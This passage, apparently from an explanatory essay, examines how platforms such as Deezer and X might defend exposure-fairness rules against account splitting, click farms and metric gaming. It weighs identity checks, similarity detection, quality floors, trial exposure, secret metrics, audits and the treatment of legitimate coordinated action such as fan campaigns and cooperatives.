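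Verifying identity is the most direct defense against splitting. A platform could require a bank account or an official document and apply its exposure rule to people instead of accounts. This would exclude some people without documents and identify others who have good reason to stay anonymous. A musician with two unrelated projects may also want two accounts. Asking people to prove their race or gender would be even more intrusive.

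The platform could instead look for accounts that seem to belong together. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tests this in a related setting, where data contributors share a payment. When the software merged contributors whose data was only fairly similar, it also merged honest ones, and near-copying still paid off, with a gain factor of 1.25. A stricter similarity threshold reduced the factor to 0.97. No threshold helped against contributors who divided their data among several names without copying any, and the paper concludes that detecting such splitting requires other evidence.

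Quality floors remove items before a fairness rule can promote them. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA*). The rule on unplayed tracks may also remove songs by unknown musicians, and anyone with bots can produce the few plays needed to avoid it. Excluding all AI-generated music would instead set a floor based on how the music was made, not on whether anyone likes it. Deezer's internal data shows that 57% of people have such music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users surveyed thought they had none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

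Another option is to give each newcomer a small trial and let them earn further exposure. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) argues that this can also encourage quality, since creators decide how much to invest before the platform knows anything about them. But trials have to be limited per provider, because at 100 trial plays per track, the AI-generated music that reaches Deezer in a day would use up nine million plays.

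Creators can also game the results of a trial. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that rewarding early engagement gives creators a reason to use click farms. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) shows that learning methods generally do badly if they ignore providers' ability to manipulate click rates. Trials also weaken the reward for quality if they take up too much of the feed. If a platform assigns 20% of its exposure at random, only the other 80% depends on what creators make.

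A platform can hide its metric or keep changing it, as X does with its weights. Either approach makes gaming harder, but providers with analysts and many posts to experiment with will work out the rules sooner than small ones. Unfair treatment also becomes harder to detect. Franck and Peitz note in *Recommendation Power* (2026) that businesses often can't tell whether a competitor ranks higher because of relevance, payment or the platform's own interests. If the clickbait model is right, secrecy may also lower quality by making creators spend more on gaming.

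Auditors can check outcomes that the system doesn't optimize. For example, if a platform equalizes exposure between accounts, auditors could count how many different people receive the resulting income. If it ranks by clicks, auditors could ask users a month later whether they were glad they saw what they clicked on. Such checks are slow and expensive, and they stay informative only while providers have no reason to target them.

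An ordinary A/B test can't replace these audits. Hron and colleagues explain that creators need time to adapt, and that a platform can't easily assign them to separate groups without cutting each creator off from part of the audience. They propose simulating creators' responses before launching a new ranking. This could identify bad incentives early, but its reliability depends on how realistic the simulated creators are.

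### Coordinated action that may be legitimate

Some organized attempts to influence a ranking are not attacks. Fans may agree to play a new album on its release day, customers may boycott a seller over its treatment of workers, and creators may jointly stop posting to demand better terms. In the data, the fans' behavior could look much like that of a streaming farm, where someone pays people to play certain songs.

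The payment rules suggest a way to handle this without judging anyone's motives. If each subscriber's money goes only to the artists they play, 1,000 fans can direct all their own money to one musician, but they can't take anyone else's by leaving an album on repeat overnight. A ranking could similarly limit how much each verified user's activity counts, though large groups would still have more influence than small ones. This extension to ranking is an inference, and it would not help against a farm that pays thousands of real people.

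Rules against splitting should also let providers join together without losing exposure. Under an equal share per account, ten craft workers among 100 sellers together get 10% of the exposure. If they form a cooperative and sell through one account, there are 91 accounts and their combined share falls to 1.1%. A platform could avoid this by counting the cooperative's members, but it would then have to verify that they exist.
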